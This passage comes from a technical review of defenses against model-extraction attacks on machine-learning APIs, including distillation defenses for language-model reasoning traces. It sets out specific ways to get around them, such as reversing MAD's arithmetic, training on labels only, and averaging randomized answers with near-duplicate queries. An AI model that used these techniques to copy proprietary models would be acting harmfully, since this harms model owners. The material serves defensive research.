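Noise that preserves the order of the scores never changes the top label. It had no effect on the clothing dataset but worked almost as well as reverse sigmoid on CIFAR-10. A sine-wave distortion barely hindered the clones. Reverse sigmoid was the only method that substantially lowered the clones' agreement with the original model on all six datasets while usually keeping the top label. It also returns the same scores each time a query is repeated, so an attacker can't average out the distortion.

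### Attackers who know the formula

Lee and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew about the defense, and tried four ways around it on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Clone agreement |
|---|---|
| Add the same defense layer to the clone | 10% |
| Train with squared error | 18% |
| Learn to undo the distortion | 22% |
| Use only the top label | 78% |

In the first attack, the attacker applies the reverse sigmoid to the clone's output during training. If the clone's distorted scores match those the API returns, its undistorted scores should match the original model's. But where the curve slopes downward, the clone has to lower its undistorted score to raise the distorted one, so training can push it toward the wrong class. The resulting clone did no better than random guessing among ten classes.

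The second attack uses the squared difference between the two sets of scores instead of cross-entropy, which the defense was designed to exploit. The published scores are just as ambiguous under this measure.

For the third, the researchers gave the attacker 16,670 pairs of true and published scores, which a real attacker would have trouble getting. They trained a small neural network on these pairs to turn published scores back into true ones. The network recovered part of the lost information, but less when the distortion was large.

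All three clones did worse than the 40% that a thief reached on the same dataset by training on the uncorrected scores. The attacks were probably poorly tuned, since partly corrected scores should not otherwise train a worse clone than uncorrected ones. These failures are therefore weak evidence that the distortion is hard to undo, and later attackers restored distorted scores much more successfully.

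### Why labels alone are enough

The fourth attack nearly matched the 82% that the thief got with no defense, and it requires no knowledge of the formula. The thief keeps only the label with the highest published score. If the defense never changes the top label, the thief gets the same training examples as from an API that returns only labels, no matter how the scores are distorted.

In *ModelGuard*, a paper that proposes a rival defense, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran the Knockoff attack with 50,000 queries, using the same images throughout. On CIFAR-10, the label-only clone had the same accuracy, 83.51%, with no defense, against reverse sigmoid, and against the label-preserving variant of gradient poisoning, which chooses false scores to misdirect the clone's training. *QUEEN* (2024) also reports identical accuracy in all three cases, at 83.78%.

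Therefore, no label-preserving defense can do better than withholding the scores. This limit is most useful for classifiers with many classes. Tang and colleagues also measured how close reverse sigmoid comes to it when the L1 distance is held to about 1.

| Owner's classifier | Clone accuracy, true scores | Reverse sigmoid, thief trusts the scores | Thief uses labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
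| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 62.8% | 55.5% |
| Everyday objects, 256 kinds | 83.0% | 76.9% | 72.5% |
| Birds, 200 species | 71.3% | 57.7% | 49.1% |

On all four tasks, a thief who trusted the false scores built a better clone than one who used only the labels. The defense was meant to make the scores so harmful that a thief would do better to discard them, and at this level of distortion it failed. The loss of nearly 14 points on the birds is still substantial, but withholding the scores would have caused a loss of 22.

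Reverse sigmoid harms a clone more at stronger settings. Orekondy and colleagues found that it could lower the Knockoff clone's performance by at least 20% on each of six datasets. On the digits, reducing the clone's accuracy below 80% required an L1 distance of about 1.5. When the attacker used labels instead of scores on CIFAR-10, the clone recovered most of its lost performance.

To reveal less than correct labels alone would, an owner has to give some clients wrong labels. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models (2025)* tests a crude version of this, in which the API changes 10% of its predictions at random. The changes also make the service less accurate for honest clients. Even with this defense, the paper's own label-only attack outperformed the attacks it was compared with.

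### Four times or 64 times as many queries

If thieves can always fall back on labels, distorting the scores protects a model only by forcing them to make more queries. Lee and colleagues put this at up to 64 times as many in their abstract. The figure comes from a test on handwritten digits with no defense in place. A clone trained on scores for 300 images agreed with the original model 97% of the time, while one trained on labels for 19,200 images, 64 times as many, agreed only 96% of the time.

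Ratios like this are sensitive to small differences when a task is easy. Once both clones are nearly perfect, each additional point of agreement takes very many examples, so a one-point gap can mean an enormous difference in the number of queries.

On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller. A thief with true scores needed 4,800 queries to reach 78% agreement, and a thief with only labels needed 19,200, four times as many. Lee and colleagues put the 2018 price of image classification at $1 to $10 per thousand queries, so the additional 14,400 queries would have cost $14 to $144. For a thief who can photograph or download more inputs, the extra queries add only a short delay. They matter more if the inputs are medical records or employees' faces, because the thief then has to find four times as many.

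Even after 19,200 queries, the label-only clone's scores also resembled the original's less closely than those of a clone trained on true scores. This would not matter to a thief who only wants free labels, but Lee and colleagues suggest that it could hinder one who wants to prepare adversarial examples. That is plausible, since withholding scores had such an effect in Juuti and colleagues' tests on traffic signs.

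### What honest clients lose

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the classifier is right, so that answers with a score of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. Many clients rely on calibrated scores. Tang and colleagues give the example of spotting inputs unlike anything the model was trained on.

Reverse sigmoid destroys calibration and can also change how a client's cases rank. With two classes and the settings used above, the API would publish a 70% chance of fraud as 0.66, a 90% chance as 0.79 and a 99.8% chance as 0.72. The bank that has staff to check only the most suspicious payments would then check those with a 99.8% chance of fraud after those with a 90% chance.

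Lee and colleagues reply that the distortion is largest when the model is most confident, and that the client's decision is then unlikely to change. This is true for clients who act on the top label, but not for the bank, which decides by comparing one confident answer with another. The owner could tell honest clients how to correct the scores as far as possible, but a thief could sign up and get the same instructions.

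Returning only the label can distort the answer less than reverse sigmoid does. For the picture with a true fox score of 0.90, the L1 distance from the true scores is 0.20 for a bare label and 0.48 for reverse sigmoid. For the blurry picture with a fox score of 0.70, the bare label is further off, at 0.60 compared with 0.26. An owner whose classifier is usually confident would therefore do better to return labels alone, which also give a thief nothing that reverse sigmoid doesn't already reveal.

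## Choosing altered scores that misdirect the clone's training

Reverse sigmoid distorts every answer with the same fixed curve. In 2019 Orekondy and colleagues proposed MAD (maximizing angular deviation), which instead calculates, for each answer, the altered scores that would most misdirect a clone's training. Like reverse sigmoid, it works without retraining the model or identifying attackers. The full version of MAD sometimes changes the top label, but a variant called MAD-argmax always preserves it.

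### How one answer changes a clone

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The larger clones in the tests of MAD had more than 100 million weights. For each answer from the API, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the cross-entropy between the clone's scores and the API's. These results form the gradient, which the algorithm uses to move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the cross-entropy fastest.

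For an image $x$ with published scores $y$, a clone $F$ with weights $w$ moves in the direction

$$u = -\nabla_w\Big(-\sum_k y_k \log F_k(x;w)\Big) = \sum_k y_k\,\nabla_w \log F_k(x;w) = G^{\mathsf T}y.$$

The matrix $G$ has one row per class. Row $k$ is the direction of change in the clone's weights that raises the logarithm of its score for class $k$ fastest. The clone's step is an average of these rows, weighted by the API's scores. If the garden camera returns fox 0.80, dog 0.15, cat 0.05, the step goes mostly toward "fox" and a little toward the other two. The API's owner can therefore influence the step by changing the scores, without access to the clone.

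If the API publishes different scores, $\tilde y$, the clone's step becomes $G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y$. MAD looks for the scores that turn the step through the largest angle:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\|\frac{G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y}{\|G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y\|}-\frac{G^{\mathsf T}y}{\|G^{\mathsf T}y\|}\right\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\tilde y-y\|_1\le\epsilon.$$

Each fraction is a unit vector, and the squared distance between two unit vectors is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, which grows with the angle $\theta$ between them. The published scores must also be non-negative and sum to 1. The limit $\epsilon$ caps the L1 distance between the true and published scores and is the only setting the owner has to tune.

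Calculating $G$ exactly would require the clone's weights, which the owner doesn't have, so MAD uses a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues tried stand-ins with accuracies of about 25%, 50% and 75%, and an untrained one with random weights. The untrained network gave the strongest defense. They suggest that a network with a high loss produces more useful gradients. The owner could also keep the random weights secret, so that an attacker who has read the paper still couldn't predict which false answer the API will choose.

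### Finding the false answer

Ordinary optimization methods handle this problem badly. The angle is zero at the true scores and grows in every direction from there, so the result depends heavily on where the search starts. MAD uses a shortcut with two steps. It first considers each pure class, an answer that gives one class a score of 1 and the rest 0, and keeps the one that would turn the clone's step the most, $y^*$. It then mixes this pure class into the true answer as far as the limit allows:

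$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,y^*, \qquad \alpha=\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\|y-y^*\|_1},\,1\right).$$

The paper's pseudo-code has "max" where it should have "min". Anyone who copied it literally would always get an $\alpha$ of at least 1, and the API would not enforce the limit.

If the stand-in is a softmax regression model, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Then $G^{\mathsf T}y$ is $(y-p)$ times the input, where $p$ is the stand-in's answer. The input is the same whatever the API publishes, so the angle depends only on $y-p$. Suppose the stand-in gives each of the camera's three classes a score of 1/3. For the true answer (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), $y-p$ is (0.467, −0.183, −0.283).

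| Pure class | Its direction, $y^*-p$ | Angle from the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | (0.667, −0.333, −0.333) | 7° |
| Dog | (−0.333, 0.667, −0.333) | 113° |
| Cat | (−0.333, −0.333, 0.667) | 127° |

MAD chooses cat. The L1 distance from the true answer to a pure cat is 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.95 = 1.90, so with a limit of 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.5 / 1.90 = 0.263. The API publishes fox 0.589, dog 0.111, cat 0.300. The new direction, (0.256, −0.223, −0.033), is about 30 degrees from the old one. Fox is still the top label, but the score for cat is now almost three times the score for dog, instead of a third of it.

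The clone's step also becomes shorter, and its component in the original direction is 51% as long as before. The clone therefore learns about half as much from this picture as it would have from the true scores, and it also moves partly sideways.

The shortcut does not always find the best answer. The scores fox 0.55, dog 0.40, cat 0.05 are also 0.5 away from the truth and keep fox on top, and they would turn the step by 36 degrees. MAD does not find them because it picks the class that turns the step most when mixed in completely, and then mixes in only a quarter of it.

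With a limit above about 0.81, the camera would report a cat. To prevent this, MAD-argmax replaces the pure classes with answers that split the probability equally between the true top label and some set of other classes, such as half fox and half cat. There are 512 such answers to try with ten classes, but about $10^{60}$ with 200, so the owner could search only some of them.

### Six classifiers, four attacks

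Orekondy and colleagues tested MAD on six image classifiers against four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. The attacks were Knockoff, Jacobian-based augmentation, and two variants of it by Juuti's group, called JB-self and JB-top3. Knockoff was the strongest against every undefended classifier.

| Owner's classifier | Owner's accuracy | Jacobian-based augmentation | JB-self | JB-top3 | Knockoff |
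|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.4% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 87.3% | 99.1% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 92.0% | 38.7% | 45.8% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 28.6% | 20.7% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 5.3% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| Birds, 200 species (CUB200) | 80.4% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 21.5% | 65.1% |
| Everyday objects, 256 kinds | 80.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 29.5% | 74.6% |

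On the digits, MAD lowered the Knockoff clone's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the JB-top3 clone's from 87.3% to 35.7%, while the owner's accuracy fell by less than one point. On the birds, the Knockoff clone's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the owner's fell by two points. MAD did no better on the birds than returning only labels, which doesn't reduce the owner's accuracy, but clients still received scores under MAD. MAD was far more effective than returning only labels on the digits, where labels alone are enough to train a nearly perfect clone.

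MAD also brought the digit clone below 80% accuracy with less distortion, at an L1 distance of 0.95 compared with about 1.5 for reverse sigmoid or random noise. Much of reverse sigmoid's distortion comes from flattening the scores until all the classes look similar. Orekondy and colleagues measured this flattening with entropy, which is at most 3.32 bits for ten classes. When both defenses changed the digit scores by an L1 distance of 1.0, the average entropy was 3.02 bits for reverse sigmoid and 1.79 for MAD-argmax.

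According to the abstract, MAD raised the attacker's error rate by a factor of up to 85. Such ratios look most impressive when the undefended clone makes very few errors. In the digit result, for example, the error rate rose from 0.9% to 30.2%, a 34-fold increase.

### What the gradient contributes

To test whether the stand-in's gradients help MAD, the researchers removed them in two ways. One version shifted the scores toward a randomly chosen class, which worked poorly. The other replaced $G$ with an identity matrix, so that MAD changed the direction of the score vector rather than the direction of the clone's training step. This version always boosts the least likely class, and it did only slightly better. The full method beat both, so the gradients help even though they come from an untrained network.

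In the camera example, MAD also picks the least likely class. For a deep network, the rows of $G$ differ in length and partly overlap, so MAD can pick different classes for two images with the same scores.

The researchers also measured how far MAD changed the direction of a real clone's training steps. In the first test, they gave the defense the weights of a CIFAR-10 clone. In the second, the defense had only its stand-in for the clone, and the researchers attacked classifiers for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10.

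| Limit $\epsilon$ | Average angle, clone's weights known | Average angle, weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4° | 2.9° to 3.6° |
| 0.5 | 15.9° | 17.1° to 18.8° |
| 1.0 | 24.9° | 34.5° to 37.8° |
| 2.0 | 114.7° | 76.5° to 91.3° |

The two tests trained the clones differently, which may explain why the angles at 1.0 were larger with unknown weights. The results are still good evidence that the effect extends to a clone the owner has never seen.

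An owner could not use the largest limit, because it lets the API return a completely false answer. A limit of about 1 kept the owner's accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 10% of its original value, and at that limit the clone's training steps turned by an average of 24.9 degrees. A step turned by 25 degrees still covers 91% of its length in the right direction. Lasting damage to the clone therefore depends on whether the errors from thousands of images add up or cancel out.

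### Attackers who know about the defense

Orekondy and colleagues tested several ways for an attacker to get around MAD on CIFAR-10, and none helped much. The attacker trained clones with other network designs, used other training algorithms, or sent each image several times, with and without random cropping and flipping.

The attacker's most effective countermeasure was to discard the scores and train the clone on the top label alone. This defeats MAD-argmax and any other defense that leaves the top label unchanged. Against the full version of MAD, which can change the top label, the clone was still nine points less accurate than it would have been without a defense. That loss comes from wrong top labels, some of which honest clients would also receive.

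The researchers did not test an attacker who reverses the arithmetic. Whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, MAD raises the boosted class by exactly $\epsilon/2$ and shrinks all the others in proportion. An attacker who knows that the camera's limit is 0.5 can therefore subtract 0.25 from one class and scale up the rest. Starting from (0.589, 0.111, 0.300), subtracting from cat gives the true scores, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and subtracting from fox gives (0.34, 0.18, 0.48). Dog cannot be the boosted class because its score is below 0.25. An attacker who also had the stand-in's weights could tell which of the two candidates was right, so an owner who relies on MAD should keep those weights secret.

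### Clones that outperform the API

Kariyappa and Qureshi found another weakness in MAD. When they raised its distortion until the owner's accuracy on digits fell to zero, the Knockoff clone still classified about half of them correctly. The same happened with a classifier for 17 kinds of flower.

They attribute this to correlation between the published scores and the true ones. A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose a digit classifier always gives its chosen digit a score of 1, and the limit is 1.2. For each picture of a seven, the API publishes 0.6 for some wrong digit and 0.4 for seven, so its top label is always wrong. If the wrong digit varies evenly across pictures, the published scores for sevens average 0.4 for seven and about 0.07 for each other digit. A clone that learns these averages will label sevens correctly. MAD does not spread its wrong digits that evenly, which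 would explain why real clones labeled only about half the digits correctly.

This may also explain why the two papers disagree. Orekondy and colleagues found that training on labels was the attacker's best response to MAD, while Kariyappa and Qureshi found that it made Knockoff clones less accurate than training on the scores. Light distortion leaves most top labels correct but makes the scores misleading, while heavy distortion makes most labels wrong but still leaves the correct class with the second-highest score. An attacker can train one clone on the labels and another on the scores, then keep the better one.

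At more usable settings, the flower clone reached 63.6% accuracy against MAD and 14.3% against Adaptive Misinformation, the rival defense that Kariyappa and Qureshi were proposing. The owner's accuracy fell from 98.2% to about 91% with either defense. The comparison favors Adaptive Misinformation because it targets inputs unlike the training data, and the attacker sent general photographs from ImageNet.

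### The cost of one pass per class

For every query, MAD has to calculate every row of $G$, which takes one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) through the stand-in per class. On a graphics processor of the time, this raised the time per answer from 0.9 to 6.5 milliseconds for the digit classifier, from 4.5 to 447 for the 200 bird species, and from 4.9 to 816 for the 256 kinds of object. A smaller stand-in reduced the 816 milliseconds to about 300.

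A client who sends one photograph would hardly notice a delay of 0.8 seconds, but the owner has to supply that computing time for every query. At 816 milliseconds each, a million queries a day would keep more than nine such processors busy around the clock. The undefended model would need one processor for less than an hour and a half. Kariyappa and Qureshi's defense less than doubles the computation.

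### Gradient redirection

Mantas Mazeika and two colleagues tackled both the cost and the canceling errors in *How to Steer Your Adversary*. Their method, gradient redirection, pushes the clone's step toward a direction $z$ that the owner chooses:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^{\mathsf T}\tilde y,\,z\rangle=\max_{\tilde y}\ \tilde y^{\mathsf T}(Gz).$$

The limit on the L1 distance is the same as before. The list $Gz$ contains one number per class, which measures how much a unit of probability on that class would push the clone toward $z$. To get the best answer, the API moves up to $\epsilon/2$ of probability to the class with the highest number. It takes this from the class with the lowest number, then from the next lowest if that class has no probability left. The researchers prove that no other answer within the limit does better.

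In the camera example, let $z$ point directly away from the true step. The numbers are then −0.467 for fox, 0.183 for dog and 0.283 for cat, times a constant that doesn't affect their order. The API moves 0.25 from fox to cat and publishes (0.55, 0.15, 0.30). The clone's progress in the right direction falls to 43% of its original value, compared with 51% under MAD. The angle is 29 degrees, slightly smaller than under MAD, because this method doesn't maximize the angle. On real networks, gradient redirection beat MAD on both measures.

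The API can also calculate $Gz$ without first calculating $G$, using a technique called double backpropagation. Getting the whole list this way takes about as much computation as three additional forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. In the researchers' timings, the bird classifier took 0.42 seconds to return an answer with this method, compared with 2.66 seconds with MAD.

The researchers also trained the stand-in briefly on the attacker's own queries, which worked better than using random weights. Orekondy and colleagues had found that random weights worked better, possibly because their trained stand-ins had learned from the owner's data. The researchers also stopped using the direction that points away from each true step, since the errors it causes on one image can cancel those on another. They instead used a list of ones for every image, which pushes every weight the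 same way each time. This direction isn't especially harmful in itself, but the errors accumulate because it never changes.

The table shows clone accuracy when each defense lowers the owner's accuracy by one point. "Related" images show the same kinds of things as the owner's training data.

| Owner's classifier | Attacker's images | No defense | MAD | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
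| CIFAR-10 | Related | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated | 89.8% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Related | 64.5% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated | 55.5% | 47.8% | 44.8% |
| Birds | Related | 59.7% | 50.4% | 45.9% |
| Birds | Unrelated | 58.7% | 44.6% | 42.1% |

Gradient redirection was better in every row of the table, but sometimes only slightly. It reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 clones by only about seven points, so a thief would still have a useful model. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers limited the L1 distance to 0.5. An attacker with related images then got a CIFAR-10 clone with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% under MAD.

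These results also assume that the owner has all the attacker's queries before answering any of them, because the stand-in trains on them. The owner of a live API has to answer each query as it arrives and doesn't know which ones come from an attacker. The researchers suggested continual training as a solution but did not test it.

Training on labels alone gave the attacker a worse clone in most settings, but strong distortion affected these clones less. In an idealized test with full access to the clone, the researchers also steered it into giving a chosen answer to a secret image, and that answer could serve as a watermark.

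### Reasoning traces from language models

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so MAD would need tens of thousands of backward passes per token. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) avoid this with a calculation much like gradient redirection. They want to prevent distillation from reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

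The owner measures how well a stand-in language model with weights $\theta$ does on a set of problems, and calculates the gradient of its loss, $\nabla\ell$, once. Moving the weights along this gradient makes the stand-in worse. For each possible next token $t$, the owner needs to know how far training on that token would push the stand-in in this harmful direction:

$$\Delta(t)=\langle\nabla\ell(\theta),\,\nabla_\theta\log p(t;\theta)\rangle\approx\frac{\log p(t;\theta+h\nabla\ell)-\log p(t;\theta)}{h}.$$

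The middle expression is $Gz$ again, with tokens as the classes and $\nabla\ell$ as the direction. The approximation on the right uses a very small number $h$ and requires only two copies of the stand-in, one of them slightly damaged. The owner runs both once per token and compares their predictions for the whole vocabulary. The model then samples each token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{owner}}(t)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(t)\right),$$

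where $\tau$ is the usual setting for randomness, called temperature, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defense.

Savani and colleagues tested the method on math problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the owner's and a 3-billion-parameter model from another family as the clone. The method could make the clone perform worse after training on the traces than without that training, while the owner's model still solved 70% of the problems. Raising the temperature alone had the same effect on the clone only when the accuracy of the owner's model fell to 20%.

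Customers may want to read the model's reasoning, so measuring only accuracy understates the harm to them. In one published trace, the model responds to a question about the price of paintings by repeating the word "fiber" and saying that it only handles one kind of computer request, then solves the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 59% of an average altered trace had no meaningful content. This lack of content also makes the altered passages easy for an attacker to recognize.

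In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who sends no extra queries but gives more weight to the traces that help the clone most. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Their own defense, Product-of-Experts, takes less computation. It blends the owner's predictions with those of a weaker stand-in and needs no gradients.

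| Defense | Owner's accuracy | Clone, all traces weighted equally | Clone, useful traces weighted more | Time to generate a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |

Against this attacker, antidistillation sampling reduced the owner's accuracy about as much as the clone's, and nearly tripled the time. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) similarly recovered most of the clone's lost accuracy with simple clean-up of the traces and more queries. They point out that honest users of a less accurate model would also have to repeat some questions, so it makes little sense to assume that an attacker asks each one only once.

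Newer methods are designed to keep the traces readable. After the model has finished, Hartman and colleagues delete sentences that strongly influence the later reasoning, such as plans and self-checks. The final answers stay the same, but the explanations get worse. On MATH, a harder set of problems, another language model rated the original traces 4.62 out of 5 for coherence, fluency and completeness. The rating fell to 4.34 with up to five sentences deleted and to 2.56 with up to 30.

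*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also aims for cleaner text and warns against defenses that keep the right answer but fill the reasoning with nonsense. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the reasoning traces, and paraphrasing them with a program called DIPPER did not remove the effect.

A company that copies a model by training on its traces would normally continue with reinforcement learning, in which the clone attempts many problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, added this stage in tests with small models. Clones trained on traces from antidistillation sampling then performed almost as well as clones trained on clean traces, even at a setting where the owner's model lost 30% of its accuracy. Only the strongest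 setting still limited the clone's performance, and there the owner's model lost 86% of its accuracy.

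## Giving false answers only to selected queries

Reverse sigmoid and MAD distort the scores on every query, including those from honest clients. Two defenses from 2019 give false answers only to queries whose true answers seem most likely to help a thief. The boundary differentially private layer randomizes labels near the boundary between two classes. Adaptive Misinformation gives wrong scores for inputs unlike the training data.

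### Random labels near the boundary

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) describes a defense layer for two-class models that return only a label. Many label-only attacks search for the decision boundary, because labels change only there. The researchers expected most honest queries to fall well away from it, so their layer randomizes the label of any query within a distance Δ of the boundary, where Δ is set by the model's owner. They call this region the boundary-sensitive zone.

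A neural network has no simple formula for its boundary, so the layer has to test each query. For a query with $d$ features, the layer runs the model on $2d$ copies, each with one feature raised or lowered by Δ. If any copy gets a different label, the boundary lies between that copy and the query, so the query is in the zone.

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income and savings total at least 10, and Δ is 1. An applicant with an income of 5.5 and savings of 4 is refused, but the copy with an income of 6.5 is approved, so the query is in the zone. For an applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 3.5, no copy reaches 10, so the layer returns the true label.

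The test is exact if the boundary is straight nearby and distance means the sum of the changes to all the features. With ordinary straight-line distance, the test misses some queries. An applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 3.9 is 0.78 from the boundary, but raising either feature by 1 gives a total of 9.9, and the applicant is still refused.

The layer's guarantee adapts the idea of differential privacy. Take any two queries in the zone, with true labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ and published labels $A(y_1)$ and $A(y_2)$. The published labels should barely help a client tell whether the true labels are the same:

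$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[y_1=y_2 \mid A(y_1),A(y_2)]}{\Pr[y_1\ne y_2 \mid A(y_1),A(y_2)]} \le e^{\epsilon}.$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. To meet it, the layer flips each label in the zone with some probability $q$. If two published labels match, the true labels are the same if the layer kept both or flipped both, and different if it flipped exactly one. When both cases are equally likely beforehand, the ratio is $[(1-q)^2+q^2]/[2q(1-q)]$. Setting this equal to $e^\epsilon$ gives

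$$q = \frac12 - \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\epsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\epsilon}}.$$

In their main tests, Zheng and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01, which makes $q$ about 46.5%. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) quotes the same formula but gives 48% for this setting, which is a little too high.

### What the layer cost thieves and customers

The researchers trained logistic regression models and small neural networks to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones and to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They scaled every feature to between −1 and 1 and set Δ to 1/8. The attacker used up to 20,000 queries to search along lines for the boundary. The layer lowered the clone's agreement with the original by up to 12 percentage points on inputs in the zone.

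They also compared the layer with flipping labels at random everywhere. When both methods gave the clone the same overall agreement, the clone trained on the layer's answers was five to seven points worse inside the zone. Concentrating the noise near the boundary therefore protects it better, which matters most against a thief who wants to prepare adversarial examples.

*Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a later journal version by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, measured the harm to customers on ordinary test data. For most of the eight models, more than 80% of answers stayed true, and for four the share was close to 90%. Even 10% false answers is a lot for a classifier. Since the layer flips 46.5% of the labels in the zone near the boundary, that rate also implies that more than a fifth of ordinary queries fell there.

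Zheng and colleagues defend this trade-off with an example in which the layer lowered the clone's agreement with the original model by seven points and the service's accuracy by 11. They argue that the thief had needed 15,000 queries to gain those seven points, while the 11 points amount to only about 1,500 wrong answers. But customers care about how often answers are wrong, and one in nine is a high rate.

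The journal version also extends the layer to models with more than two classes. The layer finds the most common class among the altered copies that changed label, and randomly swaps the true label with that class. The researchers tested the extended layer against ActiveThief, the attack by Pal's group that sends selected public photographs. When the attacker chose photographs at random, the layer lowered agreement by only 1.5 points on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When the attacker looked for photographs near the boundary, agreement fell by 4 points on the digits and 2.7 on CIFAR-10.

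The effect is small partly because random photographs are not especially likely to fall near a boundary, and partly because the copy test is poorly suited to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a full test would take 6,144 extra runs of the model. Changing a single number also rarely changes the label. The researchers acknowledge that the test may be unreliable with so many features. They suggest measuring distance inside the network, where there are fewer numbers to change, or using gradients.

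### Averaging the noise away

The layer's coin flips come from randomized response, a survey method that Stanley Warner published in 1965. Respondents randomize their answers to an embarrassing question, so no single "yes" proves anything about the person who gave it. The researcher can still estimate how many people would truthfully say yes because the randomness averages out over the survey, and a thief can exploit the same property.

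In one example, a lender's model approves incomes above 0.667, and Δ is 0.1. The thief wants the true label at 0.60, which is "refuse". If every query gets a new random answer, each answer is "refuse" with probability 53.5%. After $n$ answers, "refuse" leads "approve" by about $0.07n$ on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}$. After 100 answers, the expected lead is 7, with a standard deviation of 10, and the majority is right about 76% of the time. After 1,080 answers, the expected lead is about 76, with a standard deviation of 33, and the majority is right 99% of the time.

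| $\epsilon$ | Chance of a false label in the zone | Answers needed to be 95% sure | Answers needed to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.5% | about 540 | about 1,080 |
| 0.08 | 40.0% | about 65 | about 130 |
| 1 | 16.0% | 5 | 9 |

Even at the strongest of these settings, 1,080 queries would have cost $0.54 at Google's 2016 minimum price. Averaging recovers only the label, so the thief still has to mount a label-only attack, but the labels are now reliable.

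Zheng and colleagues anticipated repeated queries, so the layer stores each randomized answer and returns it whenever the same query comes back. Sending an income of 0.60 a thousand times returns the same answer every time. But an income of 0.6000001 counts as a new query and gets a new random answer, even though its true label is almost certainly the same. The thief can send a thousand incomes this close to 0.60 and use the majority answer to estimate the true label.

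The owner could round inputs before looking up the stored answer, so that near-identical queries get the same answer. The thief would then have to space the queries more widely. With one feature, there might be too few distinct queries on the same side of the boundary, but with 100 features there are an enormous number of nearby combinations. Storing answers therefore stops the simplest form of the attack and makes the others somewhat harder.

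The formal guarantee ensures only that any two answers reveal very little about the boundary, so an adversary can still learn it by averaging thousands of answers. The paper's claim that an adversary cannot learn the boundary "no matter how many queries are issued" does not follow from this guarantee.

### Flooding the API with repeats

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a query-flooding attack against the layer. The attack chooses a set of independent queries, sends each one many times and averages the answers. The targets were three logistic regression models, trained on data about mushrooms, iris flowers and bank customers. The clones agreed with the originals on 61% to 67% of inputs after 1,000 queries, and on 88% for all three models after 20,000.

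They ran the layer at $\epsilon = 1$, where it flips only 16% of labels in the zone. As the table shows, averaging takes less than a hundredth as many queries there as at the 0.01 that Zheng's group used. The paper also doesn't mention caching answers, which would make exact repeats useless. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes a later attack on the layer more carefully, as successful when the layer does not cache its answers.

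In a follow-up, Yan and colleagues automated the choice of the number of repeats, doubling it until the estimates were precise enough. The clones' accuracy and agreement stayed above 80% against the layer, again at $\epsilon = 1$ and with no mention of stored answers. Both papers show that fixed random noise fails if an attacker can draw it repeatedly. They are weaker evidence about the layer as its designers described it, because neither attack uses slightly altered copies, which would get around the stored answers.

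Both groups responded with noise that changes over time. Li's group sorts queries randomly into sets and gives each set a different amount of noise, which held the clones' agreement to about 50%, no better than guessing. The owner's logistic regression models were around 86% accurate. Yan's group lowers $\epsilon$ as a monitor estimates that clients have learned more, which kept the clones' agreement between 50% and 60%. The drawback is that an honest customer who uses the service heavily gets less and less reliable answers.

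### More queries, or a fair coin

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that randomizing answers raises the number of queries a thief needs but does not prevent extraction. They connect model stealing with active learning, which studies how to choose the most useful examples to have labeled. People who label data make mistakes, so active learning methods can cope with some false labels.

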